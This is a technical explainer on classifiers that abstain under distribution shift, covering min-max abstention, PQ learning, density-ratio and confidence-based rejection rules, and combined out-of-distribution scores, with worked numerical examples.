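Min-max abstention rejects inputs in the most crowded gap with probability 85% and inputs in the second most crowded with probability 60%, so it accepts an average of six from each. Accepting these inputs does not raise the worst-case cost, because the other gaps already allow six errors and the true interval can cover only one gap.

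### A problem with no unknowns

The minimisation involves only the training data, the test inputs, h, c and C, all of which the learner has. It does not involve P, Q or f. Kalai and Kanade call this their key insight, and most of the proof follows from it.

1. The true function f is in V, so the actual cost is at most the worst-case cost of the chosen probabilities.
2. The chosen probabilities have the lowest worst-case cost of all, so theirs is at most that of any other rule, including a rule that uses P and Q.
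3. Any bound on the worst-case cost of such a rule therefore also bounds the actual cost of the algorithm.

The soft rule serves as the rule in step 2. With threshold k, it rejects a share D_k of the test inputs on average, at a cost of cD_k. To bound its errors, Kalai and Kanade use the earlier replacement argument, which builds a sample from P and keeps each accepted input in it with probability 1/k. The argument must cover every function in V, so it considers the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted inputs. On average, at least a fraction 1/k of those disagreements remain in the new sample. The soft rule's worst-case error is therefore at most kw on average, where w is the average, over samples of n fresh inputs from P, of the largest share on which any function in V disagrees with h.

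The soft rule is used only in the proof, so the algorithm never has to compute it. Since the argument works for every k of at least 1, the algorithm's average cost is at most the minimum over such k of cD_k + kw. This is the earlier guarantee for known P and Q, with w in place of e, the error rate of h. The guarantee is usually weaker when the distributions are unknown, because w allows for the worst function in V instead of the true one and is therefore usually larger than e.

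A counting argument bounds w:

1. Pool the n training inputs with n fresh inputs from P. Functions in C can label these 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways.
2. Suppose two of these labellings differ on j inputs. Both samples come from P, so the chance that all j differences fall in the fresh half is at most 2^(−j).
3. There are fewer than (2n)^(2d)/2 pairs of labellings. Adding up the chances over all pairs shows that the largest disagreement is at most 2d log₂(2n) inputs on average, and w is at most this number divided by n.

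### The guarantees in numbers

The optimisation stops within 1/n of the lowest worst-case cost, which raises the additive term slightly, to 2d log₂(3n)/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.03. Kalai and Kanade prove three guarantees for classification:

- On a batch of test inputs from Q, the average cost is at most c times the total variation distance plus 2d log₂(3n)/n.
- On a future input from Q, the average cost is at most the minimum over k ≥ 1 of cD_k + 2dk log₂(3n)/n.
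- If an adversary replaces some of n test inputs drawn from P, the cost is at most c times the share replaced plus (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n. With probability at least 1 − δ over the original samples, this holds for all possible replacements at once.

With δ = 0.05, the additive term in the adversarial guarantee is 0.029. For the same d and n, Rejectron's guarantee allows a test error of 57% and a training rejection rate of 29%.

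Rejecting everything costs c, so a bound is informative only if it is below c. In the five-group example with c = 0.1, a class with d = 10 would have the following bounds on its average cost.

| n | Additive term at k = 1 | Best k | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0297 | 1 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 | 0.0036 | 2 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 12 | 0.015 |

With more data, the bound approaches 0.010, the cost of rejecting only group E. The best k also rises, but the operator does not have to adjust anything because the algorithm has no threshold. The actual cost can be lower than this, for instance if all the functions in V agree on group E.

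Choosing the classifier h and the rejections together would roughly halve the additive term. Kalai and Kanade mostly keep h fixed so that an operator can add the rejection step to any existing classifier that fits the training labels.

### Why a fixed cost gives a faster rate

In PQ learning, the sum of the training rejection rate and the test error has a lower bound of order √(d/n). Min-max abstention has an additive term of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Kalai and Kanade explain the difference using a region where P(x) = √(d/n) × Q(x).

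Suppose that all test inputs lie in such a region, with d = 10 and n = 10,000. Then √(d/n) is about 0.032, so the region has a density ratio of about 32 and contains about 316 of the training examples. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a classifier with 316 relevant examples has an error rate of about 10/316, or 0.032. A PQ learner can either reject the region, for a training rejection rate of 0.032, or answer and risk a test error of the same size.

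With a fixed cost, rejecting the region costs c and answering costs about 0.032. The total variation distance is 0.968, so the first term of the guarantee allows a cost of 0.968c. If c is 0.1, the learner should answer, and its cost of 0.032 is far below the 0.097 allowed. If c is 0.01, it should reject, and its cost exceeds the first term by only 0.0003, which is less than d/n = 0.001. The guarantee holds for every c because the smaller of c and s, where s = √(d/n), is never more than c(1 − s) + d/n.

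The faster rate means that the cost stays close to a benchmark that already includes rejecting the part of Q that P does not cover. It does not mean fewer errors in the region, where answering still has an error rate of 0.032. The learner doesn't have to tell which inputs in the region came from P, which Kalai and Kanade point out is impossible. The gain is clearest when P and Q are equal, because the benchmark is then zero and min-max abstention has a cost of order d/n, like an ordinary classifier, whereas the guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues stay at √(d/n).

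A PQ guarantee implies a cost guarantee, and vice versa. The earlier bound on a PQ learner's test rejection rate implies that its cost is at most c times the total variation distance plus a term of order √(d/n). To get a PQ guarantee from a cost guarantee, Kalai and Kanade hold back half of the training inputs and build an artificial test set from them, mixing in a share λ = √(d/n) of real test inputs. They set c = λ/(1 − λ), which gives the training rejection rate and the test error the same weight λ in the cost on this mixture, so dividing that cost by λ bounds their sum.

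The result has the right order, √(d/n), but poor constants. For d = 10 and a million examples, it bounds the average sum by 0.26, compared with 0.10 for Rejectron. With 10,000 examples the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. Rejectron is the better choice for an operator who wants a PQ guarantee.

### How the optimisation runs

For any one function g, the cost is linear in the rejection probabilities. The worst-case cost is the highest of these linear functions, so it is convex, and standard methods can find its minimum. But V may contain infinitely many functions, which no computer can list. Kalai and Kanade therefore use the ellipsoid method, which needs only one function at a time. It maintains an ellipsoid that contains the near-optimal choices of a and shrinks it as follows:

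1. Test the centre of the ellipsoid as a candidate for a. If one of its entries is below 0 or above 1, cut away that side and start again.
2. Otherwise, find the function g in V with the highest cost at this a.
3. Give each test input the number c − 1 if g and h disagree on it and c if they agree.
4. Multiply each rejection probability by its input's number and add up. Every choice with a lower worst-case cost has a lower total than the centre has, so discard the rest and draw a smaller ellipsoid around what remains.

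After a polynomial number of rounds, the method returns the tested candidate with the lowest worst-case cost.

In the interval example with c = 0.2, suppose the first candidate accepts everything. The costliest function covers the gap that contains forty test inputs. Those forty inputs get the number −0.8, and the other sixty get 0.2. Any better choice must therefore reject more than one of the forty for every four it rejects of the sixty.

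Step 2 uses the label-flipping trick from Rejectron, with 4n² copies of each training example and about 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies of each test input. There are at most 3n² test copies in total, so getting one training example wrong would outweigh getting every test copy wrong, and the resulting function stays in V. With n = 10,000, this requires 400 million copies of each training example. An ERM that accepts weighted examples needs only 20,000 rows.

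The polynomial running time counts each call to the ERM as a single step. Exact error minimisation is NP-hard even for simple classes such as disjunctions, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* notes that Rejectron needs such an ERM even when P is as well behaved as a Gaussian. So does min-max abstention. A better algorithm could not avoid the difficulty for every class. By the conversion above, an efficient fixed-cost learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient PQ learner for them, and hence solve the open problem of learning DNF formulas. Kalai and Kanade reply that similar reductions have worked well in practice with off-the-shelf learners such as neural networks, though without guarantees.

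### Linear regression

For linear regression, Kalai and Kanade give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time without assuming an ERM. The inputs are vectors of length at most 1. Labels may be noisy, but the average label of x is w·x for an unknown vector w, also of length at most 1. The cost of an answer is the squared difference between the prediction and w·x.

Because the labels are noisy, there may be no linear function that fits them exactly. The version space therefore contains every linear function whose mean squared difference from h on the training inputs is below a tolerance of order 1/√n. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, functions in this space can have very different slopes in that direction. Test inputs far out in that direction then have a high worst-case cost, so the algorithm rejects them.

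Flipping labels doesn't work for numerical predictions, so the learner has to find the linear function that differs most from h on the accepted test inputs. This means maximising a convex function, which is intractable in general. Here, however, there are only two constraints, one on closeness to h on the training inputs and one on the length of w, and both describe ellipsoids. This makes it a Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

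The average cost is at most c times the total variation distance plus a constant times log n/√n. The second term does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the proof's constants are so large that it falls below 0.1 only with nearly four million examples. With fewer examples, the guarantee at c = 0.1 is worse than rejecting everything.

### How far the assumptions hold

The classification guarantees require perfect labels. In the interval example with positive training inputs at 40 and 50, suppose the true interval runs from 40 to 70, but the training input at 60 is mislabelled as negative. Every interval in V then ends before 60 and labels a cluster of test inputs at 65 negative, so the algorithm misclassifies the cluster without rejecting any of it.

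Kalai and Kanade leave noisy labels to future work and say the right model is unclear. The lower bound for noisy PQ learning does not resolve this, because its example is not a bad case for the fixed-cost model. In that example, ten test inputs each have a density ratio of 10, and one of them has an unpredictable label. Labelling all ten negative costs 0.10 and rejecting them costs c, while c times the total variation distance is 0.9c. For any c, the lower of the two costs exceeds 0.9c by at most 0.01, which is less than the noise rate of 0.02.

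The true function must also belong to C. A richer class is more likely to contain it, but also makes the version space V larger. If C consists of the functions computed by a neural network big enough to fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, V contains a function that disagrees with h on every new input. The algorithm then rejects every input that did not occur in training, for any c below 1. The class is useful only if it is small enough for the training data to determine most labels and still contains the true function. The operator cannot check the second condition from the data.

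The algorithm also needs its test inputs in a batch. To handle a single new input, Kalai and Kanade substitute it for one member of an existing batch and rerun the whole optimisation. This gives the guarantee for future inputs, but each one requires a separate run.

The two guarantees for inputs from Q hold only on average, and Kalai and Kanade prove that this is partly unavoidable. Suppose P always produces the first of two possible inputs, and Q produces each half of the time. The training data contain no evidence about the second input's label, so if c is below one half, no algorithm can have an average cost below c for each copy of it. The total variation distance between P and Q is one half, which allows for a cost of c/2. But with some fixed probability, a batch contains at least √n more copies of the second input than expected, and the cost is then at least c/2 + c/√n. No guarantee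 that holds with high probability can have an additive term smaller than c/√n.

The effect is small at realistic sizes. With c = 0.1 and n = 10,000, c/√n is 0.001, while the additive term is 0.03. For d = 10, c/√n exceeds the additive term only beyond about 28 million examples. The adversarial guarantee also gives a high-probability bound if we treat a batch from Q as a batch from P in which an adversary has replaced a random share of the inputs, equal on average to the total variation distance between P and Q. For the five groups with n = 10,000, the cost is then at most about 0.060 with probability at least 90%, which is almost the same as the bound on the average cost.

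### Implementations and later work

Kalai and Kanade report no experiments, and min-max abstention appears to have no published implementation. The closest practical methods use parts of the idea. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which names Rejectron as its main inspiration, detects harmful shifts by training classifiers to agree with the original classifier on training data and disagree with it on test data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) trains a similar "critic" to bound a classifier's test error from unlabelled inputs. Training this critic resembles searching for the costliest function g when the system accepts every input. The bound held almost every time in the paper's experiments, but the method does not choose which inputs to reject.

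*Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization* produces a score for rejection. It trains a network on the labelled data while lowering the network's confidence on the unlabelled test inputs, so that confidence stays high only where the training labels support it. On nine of ten pairs of datasets, it detected unfamiliar inputs better than six other methods. A related earlier paper, *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016), combines several classifiers using unlabelled data and finds the lowest error achievable within a limit on rejections. Its algorithms were practical enough to test against common alternatives.

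Later theoretical work considers inputs that arrive one at a time, an extension Kalai and Kanade had suggested. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke and colleagues argue that having the whole test set in advance is often unrealistic. In their model, an adversary inserts any number of inputs into a stream of draws from P, and the learner answers or rejects each input before seeing its correct label. The learner's error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of rejected inputs that came from P. For a known P, their learner's error over T rounds is of order d² log T.

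Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce this to d log T. Their learner measures how many labellings of fresh draws from P the version space still allows. For each new input, it computes what this measure would become under each possible label. If the measure would stay large under both, the learner rejects the input. Otherwise it predicts the label that would keep the measure larger, so every mistake shrinks the measure by a constant factor. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the learner makes at most 320 mistakes, whatever the adversary does, and at most two false rejections on average.

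With a fixed cost for every rejection, the learner's total cost is at most c for each inserted input plus about 0.032 per round. This is nearly the same as min-max abstention's adversarial guarantee for a batch of that size. The sequential learner does not need the batch, but it requires knowledge of P and the correct label after each round.

Without knowledge of P, the sequential problem is harder. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, with mistakes and false rejections growing like T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues improve both to order √(dT) against an adversary who fixes the insertions in advance, and prove that this balance between the two is the best possible. The per-round rate, √(d/T), matches that of PQ learning, which also penalises rejections only when the input comes from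 P. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues mention a cost-based objective as a possible variation of their model.

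## What the ratio leaves out: the model's own errors

The density ratio depends only on how often inputs occur, so a rule based on it alone ignores where the classifier is more likely to be wrong. An operator who knew the classifier's probability of error m(x) on every input x would do best with Chow's policy, which rejects x exactly when m(x) > c and does not use the density ratio. The expected loss per test input is the sum over x of Q(x) × [c·a(x) + (1 − a(x))·m(x)], where a(x) is the probability that the system rejects x. Each a(x) appears in only one term, so the operator can choose each one separately, and the bracket is smallest when a(x) is 1 if m(x) > c and 0 otherwise.

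Q(x) multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects how much a wrong decision about x matters, but not which decision is right. P does not appear in the expression.

### Two inputs that the ratio gets wrong

Suppose that 1% of group B consists of blurred scans, which the classifier gets wrong 40% of the time. These scans are as common at test time as in training, so their density ratio is 1 and the hard rule with k = 10 accepts them. They make up 0.003 of the test distribution and add 0.0012 to the test error rate, which is four fifths of group B's errors. With c = 0.1, answering them adds 0.0012 to the expected loss, while rejecting them would add only 0.0003. To reject them, the hard rule would need a threshold below 1, but it would then also reject the rest of group B and groups C, D and E, which is 70% of the test inputs in all.

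The error guarantee still holds here, because the mistakes on blurred scans already count towards e. The ratio limits how much the error can grow between training and test, but it doesn't reduce errors already present in training.

The opposite mistake occurs if the classifier remains accurate under the shift. Suppose the scans in group D come from a new machine that produces brighter images. Brightness hardly affects the classifier, so its error rate on D is 1% instead of 14%. The hard rule with k = 10 still rejects D, which adds 0.012 to the expected loss per test input, while answering would add only 0.0012. Chow's policy would reject the blurred scans and accept the bright ones.

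### Why the ratio still matters

The operator has to estimate those error rates from labelled data. Of 1,000 labelled training inputs, about ten come from group D. Even if the classifier gets all ten right, its error rate on the group could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To establish that the rate is below 10%, the operator needs 29 examples from the group without a mistake, which means about 2,900 labelled training inputs.

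The classifier's confidence does not reliably show where it makes errors, because it can be well calibrated on average under P and still be badly wrong about a rare group. If it reported 99% confidence throughout group D but got 14% of the group wrong, its average confidence under P would be too high by only 0.0013.

Scarce data alone would not make the density ratio relevant, though, because the number of training examples in a group depends on P and n but not on Q. The ratio matters when the operator knows only the total error e. Mistakes with a total probability of 0.005 under P would add 0.010 to the test error if they were all in group C, but 0.060 if they were all in group D. Rejecting the inputs with the highest ratios first removes the most potential test error for a given share of ordinary inputs rejected, which is why the soft rule had the lowest worst-case cost.

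The choice depends on what the operator knows about each part of the test distribution. The operator can use labelled examples to measure the error rate in groups A and B, and Chow's policy is better there. In group E, the ratio is the only evidence available. Group D is an intermediate case, where labelling about 240 test inputs, 29 of them from D, could be enough to decide between the rules if the classifier got all 29 right.

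### Three ratios with similar names

Papers on rejection use "density ratio" and "likelihood ratio" to mean different things. One is the ratio of test to training inputs. Heng and Soh instead use the ratio of correctly to wrongly classified inputs, and *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of an idealised distribution to the data distribution. An input is suspicious when the first ratio is high or either of the other two is low. The next table gives all three ratios and the original error rates for the five groups. The last column uses λ = 0.1, a setting that appears below.

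| Group | Error rate | Test to training | Correct to wrong | Idealised to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.5 | 38 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 15 | 0.99 |
| C | 1% | 2 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| D | 14% | 12 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| E | 50% | infinite | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| Reject if | above 10% (c = 0.1) | above 10 (k = 10) | below 0.68 | below 0.38 |

The error rates determine the last two columns up to a constant. For the blurred scans in group B, the first ratio would still be 1, but the other two would fall to about 0.11 and 0.02, and either would lead to rejection.

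### Correctly against wrongly classified inputs

Let p_c be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. A threshold on p_c(x)/p_w(x), the score from the earlier Neyman–Pearson argument, is Chow's policy in another form:

1. If E is the overall test error without rejection, then p_c(x) = Q(x)(1 − m(x))/(1 − E) and p_w(x) = Q(x)m(x)/E.
2. Dividing one by the other gives (1 − m(x))/m(x) times the constant E/(1 − E).
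3. This falls as m(x) rises, so rejecting the lowest ratios means rejecting the highest probabilities of error.

Q(x) cancels in line 2. If we used P instead of Q, only the constant would change, so under covariate shift a ratio learned from training inputs ranks test inputs correctly wherever there are enough training inputs to learn it. The ratios under P for groups A to D are 2.5, 1.0, 0.50 and 0.03, the same order as in the table, and group E has no ratio under P.

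Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances between features, the numbers that one of a network's last layers computes for an input. They sort labelled training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For a new input, let u be the distance to the k-th nearest example in the first set and v the distance to the k-th nearest in the second (k here is a number of neighbours, not a threshold). Their score, Δ-KNN, is

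log v − log u.

The reason is that if k of N examples lie within distance u of x, the density near x is roughly k/(NV), where V is the volume of a ball of radius u. In D dimensions, V is proportional to u^D, so the estimated ratio p_c/p_w is a constant times (v/u)^D, and its logarithm rises with the score. In their experiments, they average the log distances over the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50.

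A second score, Δ-MDS, assumes that the features follow normal distributions. It fits a mean for each class and a shared covariance to the correctly classified examples, does the same for the misclassified ones, and compares the input's distances from the nearest mean in each set. Heng and Soh also add either score to RLog, the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs, after bringing the two to a similar scale.

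They test these scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on shifted versions of it, including newly collected photographs, sketches, corrupted images and artistic renditions. Every shifted test set also includes the original test images. The classifiers are a CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, and EVA, a conventionally trained network. A language model, DistilBERT, classifies Amazon reviews from a shifted test set.

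The measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all acceptance rates. The table gives it in percent, and lower is better. The two image columns average over the original ImageNet, the new photographs, the sketches and the corrupted images.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 11.5 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
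| Distance to training examples | 13.1 | 5.56 | 21.3 |
| RLog | 7.39 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 6.43 | 4.00 | 13.8 |
| Δ-MDS with RLog | 6.51 | 3.86 | 13.9 |

The second row is a novelty detector. Instead comparing an input's distances to examples the model got right and examples it got wrong nearly halves the figure for CLIP and cuts it by a third for reviews. So unfamiliarity alone was a poor guide to error on these datasets, which counts against using only the density ratio. The gain over simple confidence scores varies much more. On the reviews, the best combination (Δ-MDS with the highest predicted probability) scores 13.6, against 13.9 for the highest predicted probability alone.

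For CLIP, adding Δ-KNN to RLog reduces the area by 18% on the original ImageNet, 17% on the new photographs, and 10% on both the sketches and the corrupted images. The advantage of combining scores therefore does not come mainly from handling the shift. Heng and Soh call a shift "covariate" if the set of possible labels stays the same, which is a looser condition than requiring each input to keep its label. They do not compare their scores with an estimated ratio of test to training inputs, so their experiments do not show which would do better in a blind spot.

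The method needs few labelled examples. With 0.1% of the ImageNet training data, about one image per class, Δ-KNN with RLog scores 4.81 on the original ImageNet, about the same as RLog alone (4.83). With half of the data it improves to 3.98, and using all of it doesn't help further. Δ-MDS doesn't work with one image per class, and with ten it does much worse than RLog. Like SelectiveNet, however, these methods score each input separately, so they cannot detect repetition.

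### An idealised distribution against the data

Soen and colleagues ask on which distribution of inputs a given classifier would perform best. With no restriction, the answer would be a distribution that produces only the easiest input, so they add a penalty for moving away from the data. Let P be the data distribution, G the idealised one and L(x) the expected loss on x. They choose G to minimise

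the average of L(x) under G, plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of G from P.

A larger λ keeps G closer to the data. The solution has a simple form:

1. Write ρ(x) = G(x)/P(x). The quantity to minimise is the sum of P(x) × [ρ(x)L(x) + λρ(x) log ρ(x)], and ρ(x) must average 1 under P.
2. At the minimum, L(x) + λ log ρ(x) has the same value for every x.
3. Therefore ρ(x) = exp(−L(x)/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(−L(x)/λ) under P.

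The system rejects x if ρ(x) is at or below a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Since ρ falls as the expected loss rises, this is again Chow's policy, with a value of τ for each rejection cost. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a chi-squared penalty gives ρ(x) = 1 + (L̄ − L(x))/λ, where L̄ is the average loss under P, provided λ exceeds the greatest difference between L(x) and L̄. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order.

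No second sample of inputs enters the calculation. The idealised distribution is one that the operator would like to have, while Q in the first ratio is the one that users actually produce. In practice Soen and colleagues calculate L(x) from the classifier's own predicted probabilities, after temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant chosen to improve calibration. The score on group E therefore depends entirely on confidence that no training example supports. (Strictly, G/P is undefined there, and the table's value of 0.007 comes from putting the stipulated error rate into the formula.)

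Their experiments use sensor records of human activities, gas-sensor measurements and the MNIST handwritten digits, each with clean training labels and again with 25% of them flipped. None tests covariate shift. Three of the baselines, DEFER, GCE and CSS, train a classifier and a rejection rule together. The fourth, PredRej, adds a learned rejection rule to an existing classifier. In five-fold cross-validation with 50 thresholds, the two ratio rules usually balanced accuracy and acceptance rate at least as well as the baselines. The clearest gain was at acceptance rates above 95%, where the baselines had either no results or poor ones. On MNIST with noisy labels, the three jointly trained methods could do better. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared versions differed only in the range of acceptance rates that their thresholds covered.

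The method also saves time, because one fitted ratio works for every threshold. On MNIST, all five folds took about half an hour, while a baseline could take more than two hours for one fold at one rejection cost.

Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, defines the idealised distribution jointly over inputs and labels. The ratio then averages exp(−loss/λ) over the possible labels, whereas the original version applies the exponential to the average loss. With suitably matched thresholds, the original version rejects every input that the joint version rejects. If the loss is the classifier's log loss minus that of the true label probabilities, the joint version thresholds a skewed Bhattacharyya divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and the original version thresholds their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the loss is 1 for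 an error and 0 otherwise, both versions rank inputs by m(x), so they differ only in where the threshold is set.

### Combining a density ratio with a confidence score

A natural compromise is to reject an input if the classifier is likely to be wrong, if the input is unfamiliar, or if it is somewhat suspicious on both counts. Research on selective classification with out-of-distribution inputs derives the best way to do this. It assumes that a share π of the test inputs comes from a distribution O of unknown inputs, and the rest from P:

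Q(x) = (1 − π)P(x) + πO(x).

An error on an input from P costs 1 and rejecting that input costs c. For an input from O, answering costs u whatever the answer is, and rejecting costs a smaller amount v. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for costs of this kind:

1. Answering x contributes (1 − π)P(x)m(x) + πO(x)u to the expected loss, where m(x) is the probability of error on x if it came from P.
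2. Rejecting x contributes (1 − π)P(x)c + πO(x)v.
3. Subtracting and dividing by (1 − π)P(x) shows that the system should reject x if m(x) + (u − v) × π/(1 − π) × O(x)/P(x) > c.

If P(x) is zero, only the terms with O remain, and the system should always reject. Dividing the equation for Q by P(x) gives r(x) = 1 − π + πO(x)/P(x), so for a given nonzero π, the density ratio r(x) and the ratio O(x)/P(x) each determine the other.

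If there are no unknown inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) obtain the same combination from a slightly different objective and note the opposite special case, in which mistakes on familiar inputs are not penalized. The term with m(x) then disappears, leaving a pure density-ratio rule. They describe the general rule as a confidence threshold that varies by input. The higher the ratio, the lower the estimated error must be for the system to answer.

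The combination also resolves the objection at the start of this section. If every answer to an unknown input is wrong and every rejection has the same loss, then u = 1 and v = c. The rule becomes Chow's policy applied to the probability that the answer is wrong for either reason, and the ratio matters because it is evidence about that probability.

### What the rule assumes about unknown inputs

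The cost u is the same for every unknown input, however well the classifier would label it. This is reasonable if none of the classifier's labels is correct for the unknown inputs, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown pictures of aeroplanes. Under covariate shift, the unknown inputs do have correct labels among the classifier's own, so using the same cost for all of them can be badly wrong.

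In the five-group example, group A is half as probable at test time as in training, so at most half of Q can be a copy of P. If the share is exactly half, O gives groups A to E probabilities 0, 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The next table shows the highest error rate at which the combined rule would answer, for c = v = 0.1 and three values of u.

| Group | O/P | u = 1 | u = 0.136 | u = 0.103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
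| A | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 1 | never answers | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| C | 3 | never answers | never answers | 9.1% |
| D | 23 | never answers | never answers | 3.1% |
| E | infinite | never answers | never answers | never answers |
| Actual cost per test input | | 0.0706 | 0.0421 | 0.0259 |

With u = 1, the system rejects all of group B because half of its test inputs count as unknown, although the classifier gets 99.5% of them right. The loss is almost the same as for answering everything. With u = 0.136, the classifier's true average error rate on inputs from O, the system still rejects group C because the average includes the many errors in group E. Only the third choice, u = 0.103, handles both of the earlier cases correctly, rejecting the blurred scans in B and accepting group D if its error rate is really 1%. However, the unlabelled data would give an operator no reason to choose this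 value.

Confidence alone can also mislead when new labels appear. Suppose a pictured mushroom has a 20% probability of belonging to a known species and an 80% probability of belonging to a new one, and no other species looks like it. A classifier trained without the new species has seen only the known one with this appearance, so it predicts that species with nearly 100% confidence and is wrong 80% of the time. Narasimhan and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all known labels are equally probable for every input. The highest predicted probability is then the same for every input, so no threshold on it can separate familiar inputs from unknown ones.

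Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid having to specify π and the four costs. They require the system to accept at least a fraction φ of inputs from P, which is the same as limiting the training rejection rate to 1 − φ. Within that limit they minimise (1 − α) times the error rate among accepted inputs from P, plus α times the share of O that the system accepts. The best score is

m(x) + αφ/(1 − α) × O(x)/P(x),

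and the operator sets the threshold on held-out training inputs. With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.95, the ratio dominates in the five groups. The system rejects D, E and four ninths of C, exactly as the most powerful test did with a training rejection rate of 5%. The value of α has taken over the role of u, and it is no easier to choose under covariate shift.

### Learning the combined rule

Training data alone is not enough to estimate the ratio. Two different distributions O may require different accepted sets even when the training sample is the same. Franc and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no algorithm trained only on inputs from P can learn the best rule for every possible O, however much data it has.

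Their own method, POSCOD, uses an unlabelled sample from deployment. It trains a distinguisher between this sample and the training inputs, as in the earlier section on estimation, and adds the resulting ratio to one minus the classifier's highest predicted probability. Unlike the earlier distinguisher, this one has a ceiling below 1 on the probability that an input came from the training sample, because Q contains a copy of P and r(x) therefore can't fall below 1 − π. In the five groups, with samples of equal size, the ceiling is 2/3, which is the value for group A. POSCOD fits the ceiling along with the distinguisher's other parameters and calculates π from it.

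To identify π, the method has to assume that O is not itself a mixture that includes P. Otherwise one could move some familiar inputs into O, raise π to match, and get the same Q. The fitted formula for the distinguisher is exact if the features of both kinds of input are normally distributed with the same covariance. Otherwise it is an approximation that the operator needs to check.

Narasimhan and colleagues instead estimate the familiar share by averaging the ratio over inputs that certainly do not occur under O. In the five-group example, these would be inputs from group A, and the estimate would be 0.5, the correct value. In their experiments, though, they average over a random sample of familiar inputs. In the example, that would give 0.90, the average ratio over P, because O overlaps with groups B to D. This shortcut is safe only if unknown inputs look quite different from familiar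 ones.

### How well combined scores work

Franc and colleagues compare confidence, the ratio and their combination on ImageNet, with unknown images from five other collections. The table gives the mean, in percent, of the error rate among accepted ImageNet images and the share of unknown images accepted, averaged over all values of φ. Lower values are better.

| Unknown images | Confidence alone | Ratio alone | Combined |
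|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 17.47 | 14.25 | 6.37 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 16.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 12.70 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 13.19 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 15.65 | 6.48 |

The ratio alone is worse than confidence alone in four of the five cases, because it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images. Adding the two scores gives a figure roughly half that of the better one alone. SIRC, an earlier heuristic that multiplies two scores instead of adding them, gets 14.27 on SSB-Hard with the same ratio, compared with 6.37 for the sum.

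These gains depend on a good estimate of the ratio. The distinguisher trained on up to half of the unknown images in the collection that supplied the test images, whereas confidence used none. With ReAct, a detector that needs no unknown images, the sum scores 17.85 on SSB-Hard, slightly worse than confidence alone.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens when the unknown images change between training and use. In one test, the familiar data were CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the unknown test images were house numbers. A version of their method trained on a mixture that included unrelated random images had a combined loss of 0.289, averaged over rejection rates, compared with 0.318 for confidence alone. Another version, which used a ready-made detection score and no unknown images, had a loss of 0.204. When the unknown images in training came from the same collection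 as those in the test, the trained version was often the best.

Ready-made scores are not reliably better, however. On ImageNet, the same detection score gave the best result for five of eight collections of unknown images but did worse than confidence alone for the other three. A combination with a different detection score did worse than confidence alone for all eight. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that using a confidence score and a detection score together beats using either alone, with much larger gains for unknown images that look very different from the familiar ones than for similar ones.

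If P and Q are equal, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so a perfect estimate would add nothing to confidence, and an imperfect substitute can make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests this on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a single trained network. The substitute is the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, which is not a density ratio but serves the same purpose in many detectors. Adding this distance to two confidence measures lowered from 0.92 to 0.88 the probability that a random error ranks as more suspicious than a random correct answer.

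The loss was greater when labelled data were scarce. Gogulapati chose thresholds that guaranteed an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, a confidence measure alone accepted 85% of test images and the three-part score accepted 81%. With 250 images, no threshold on the three-part score could meet the guarantee.

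## Using the rule in a running system

A density-ratio rule needs a recent sample of unlabelled test inputs, here called the pool. Systems that work in batches already have one. For example, if a hospital reads the day's scans overnight, the waiting scans are the pool.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest running such a rule after the system has classified its inputs. An image filter has to classify each image immediately, but its operator can run the rule every day, have someone inspect the rejected images, and block the offensive ones later. Similarly, finding a cluster of unusual scans from a new disease would be useful even after the first patients had gone home.

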